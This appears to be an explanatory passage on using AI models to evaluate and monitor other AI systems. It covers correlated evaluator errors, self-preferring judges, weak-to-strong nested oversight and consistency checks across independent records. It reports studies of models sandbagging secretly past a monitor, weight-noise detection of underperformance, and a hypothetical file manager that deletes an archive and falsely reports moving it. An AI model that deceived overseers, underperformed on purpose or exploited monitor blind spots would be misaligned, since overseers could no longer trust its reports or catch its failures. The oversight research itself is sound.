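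A second evaluator catches fewer additional failures if it tends to make the same errors as the first. Suppose two evaluators each miss 10% of the file manager's failures, and the company gets an alert if either detects one. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the failures. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, both miss 0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9 of the failures.

| Correlation between misses | Failures that both miss, out of 1,000 |
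|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 64 |
| 1 | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.6, each evaluator misses 64% of the failures that the other one misses. The company would do equally well if it replaced one of them with an independent evaluator that misses 64% of all failures. A far less capable evaluator can therefore be just as useful for a second opinion, provided its mistakes are unrelated to those of the evaluator it supplements. (The 0.6 in this example is not the 60% from Helm, which describes which wrong option two models choose once both are wrong.)

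The calculation assumes that the target's failures don't depend on what the evaluators miss. If the target can identify a weakness that both evaluators share, and has some reason to exploit it, it could fail only in ways that both miss, whatever their average miss rates had been.

### Judges that resemble the model they judge

An evaluator may also give higher marks to work that resembles its own. Goel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models favoured their own outputs, a tendency called *self-preference*. Some public leaderboards that use a model as the judge therefore leave that model out of the ranking. Goel and colleagues tested whether this is enough, or whether judges also favour similar models.

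They measured similarity by how often two models agree beyond what chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as the real ones. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. Independent models would both be right on 81% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on about 0.3%, so chance agreement is about 81.3%. If the real models agree on 90% of the questions, their similarity is (0.900 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. The published measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.

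The experiment used nine judges, 39 other models and 8,707 difficult questions. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. Goel and colleagues calculated similarity and accuracy from the chosen options. The judges marked the free-form responses right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

One judge, a 72-billion-parameter model from the Qwen2.5 family, marked as correct 71% of the answers from a 7-billion-parameter model in the same family and 67% of those from a large Llama model. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right only 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Across all the judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it received averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because more accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend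 to resemble capable judges. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

Leaving the judge out of the ranking therefore does not remove the bias. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher marks. Proof would require making a model less similar to the judge without changing its ability, and there is no established way to do that.

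A judge can also give a similar model higher marks without favoring familiar wording, because it will mark any wrong answer correct if it reached the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues removed the effect of wording by using each judge's own multiple-choice answers as the answer key, then compared the resulting scores with the true ones. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, and in some cases overrated models from its own company by a large margin. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

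Lu and colleagues compared how well models check their own solutions, those of other models in their family, and those of models from other families. They tested 37 models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, mathematics and factual questions, but based the comparison mainly on 21 that had completed all stages of training.

Their measure, *verifier gain*, is the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the share of all solutions that are right. Suppose a solver produces 100 solutions, 60 of them right, and a verifier accepts 54 of the right ones. If it also accepts 12 of the 40 wrong ones, 82% of the accepted solutions are right, a gain of 22 points. If it accepts 24 of the wrong ones, the share falls to 69% and the gain to 9 points. A verifier that accepts everything has a gain of zero, even though it never rejects a right solution.

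The gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions, slightly larger when they checked solutions from other models in their family, and largest when they checked solutions from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their family, but slightly less likely to accept those from other families. Gains were larger for mathematics and logic than for most other tasks.

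Lu and colleagues suggest that the newer models gained little from checking their own work because they had already checked it while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions from the Qwen3 family and 73% from DeepSeek, but in only 1–2% from two older families. A model that misses an error while solving a problem is likely to miss it again when it rechecks the solution.

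These results favour an evaluator from another family, but they don't show how well two equally capable models from different families would check each other. The cross-family figures are averages over solvers of many sizes, so the strongest verifiers were mostly checking weaker models. The three studies also used models from 2025 or earlier, and today's models are far more capable. Goel and colleagues found, across 130 models, that the errors of models from different developers became more similar as the models became more accurate. If that trend has continued, choosing an evaluator from another family may help less now than it did in those three studies.

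### Evaluators weaker than their targets

If capable models tend to share errors, the company might choose a less capable evaluator. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimates how much this would weaken oversight. It treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a more capable system, and rates both on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about ten points in eleven games.

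Skill at oversight does not rise steadily with general ability. Below a certain level of ability, a player can't do the task at all, and above a higher level, further ability makes no difference. Engels therefore fits a separate curve for each of four games: Mafia (a party game about identifying hidden opponents), debate, a game about backdoors in computer code, and wargames.

The paper then uses the curves to study *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger model, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the backdoor game and 9.4% for the wargames. These estimates were lower for stronger systems.

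These percentages depend on the games and the fitted curves, so they are not forecasts for real AI systems. Engels estimates how often an uncertified overseer would succeed, which the argument about towers of supervisors does not cover because it concerns certainty. For a gap of this size, the estimated success rate was less than one in seven in three of the four games.

Großmann also reports proven limits on how reliably a filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones when it has less computing power than the model it guards. An evaluator as capable as its target avoids this problem but may share more of the target's errors. The company can't tell which matters more from the models' names or sizes, so it would have to measure how many of the target's actual failures each evaluator catches.

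### What an equal evaluator may have that its target lacks

An evaluator can have much more time than the system it tests, even when both are copies of the same model. A copy that manages files may have to choose its next action within a second, while the evaluator can spend an hour examining that choice. It can read the affected files, work through the consequences of a command and look for another explanation of what the file manager wrote.

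The company can also restart the file manager from the same saved state hundreds of times in a sandbox, changing one detail each time, such as the wording of an instruction. The evaluator can then compare all the runs, which the file manager can't do because it keeps no memory of earlier ones.

Running the evaluator repeatedly and following the majority is less useful, because this makes a mistake rarer only if the evaluator makes it less than half the time. If the evaluator wrongly approves a particular action 30% of the time, the majority of 21 runs will approve it only about 3% of the time. But if the evaluator wrongly approves the action 70% of the time, the majority will approve it about 97% of the time.

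An evaluator with access to the target's weights can change the target as well as observe it. Mahran discusses experiments by Tice and colleagues (2025), who added random noise to the weights of language models. Noise normally makes a model worse, but when the models were instructed to underperform, it improved their scores in all 17 combinations of model and test. According to Mahran, a small part of the input or the weights carries the instruction to underperform, and noise disrupts this part before it damages the model's main skills. An evaluator that could only send prompts to the model could not use this method.

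Tools that read the model's internal states have a limit similar to that of behavioural tests. The same reading for two internal states doesn't show that the model treats them alike, because the tool may be too coarse to register the difference.

An evaluator may gain more from sources of information that the target can't influence than from a cleverer reading of what the target writes. Suppose the file manager deletes the archive and reports that it moved the archive to the backup disk. If the company's only other record shows that the archive left its folder, the report matches that record and the lie succeeds. If a log on the backup disk also shows that nothing arrived, the report contradicts the records. Mahran proves more generally that when an evaluator checks all its sources for consistency, a system that controls only one of them can pass off one situation as another only if every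 other source gives the same reading for both. Asking the file manager for an explanation doesn't help here, because the file manager controls that too.

Known answers help for a related reason. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) ranks verification methods by where their standard of correctness comes from. A language model's own declaration that an answer is right ranks lowest. Known answers, measurements and the results of running code rank higher because they don't depend on the judgement of a similar model. Yin puts a second language model at the lowest level too, because it is external to the target but not independent of it. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that this is too strict and that independence is a matter of degree, since checking by a model from another family did improve accuracy.

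A reliable standard helps little if the target decides what the evaluator sees. Yin describes a verifier that gave the right verdict in all 42 of its test cases but failed in use because the model it was checking passed it the wrong subproblems. Verifiers may also check only what the target proposes. If the target solves x² = 4 and answers 2, substituting 2 into the equation confirms the answer but doesn't reveal that −2 is missing. Yin reports that adding verification did not improve accuracy in two of the paper's four case studies, on mathematics and code generation.

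The company can also test the evaluator by planting failures in records of the file manager's work, such as a deletion disguised as a move, and counting how many the evaluator finds. If it uses two evaluators, it can count how often both miss the same failure. This gives a direct estimate of the correlation between their errors, at least for the kinds of failure the company thought to plant.

### Model-based evaluation in practice

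Leaderboards such as AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto already use AI models to score free-form answers, which no simple program can mark. Großmann describes AI monitors that inspect the prompts, outputs and actions of systems in use. Some check each action before it takes effect, which causes delays, while others review actions afterwards, when it may be too late to prevent harm. Monitors can also pass suspicious cases to people, but this becomes difficult when there are very many cases.

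A monitor's effectiveness may depend on what the target knows about it. Mahran cites a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues, who instructed models to underperform secretly while a monitor read their reasoning and answers. Of the attempts in which the models did underperform, the monitor approved 2–6% when the models were unaware of it and 16–36% when they knew about it. It still caught most of the attempts because the models did not know what it looked for. A target with the same weights as the monitor might be better at guessing what it looks for, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

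Models also help to train other models by labelling examples or scoring answers, and differences between models seem to be useful here too. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two models had initially been less similar. This relationship weakened but did not disappear when the researchers accounted for the difference in accuracy between the models.

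Developers use their own models to measure their progress. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development led by its Claude models had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. It noted that its own models had produced the ratings behind these figures. The halting theorem does not prevent such ratings, because each piece of work is finite and complete when a model rates it. The more relevant concern is that a model may consistently credit Claude with too much or too little of the work, and rating more work would not correct that error. Independent ratings of a random sample by people who know the work would show the size and direction of the error.

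Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating every pair of judge and judged model this way, using answers known to be correct. One correction per judge would not be enough, because the same judge can overrate one model and underrate another.
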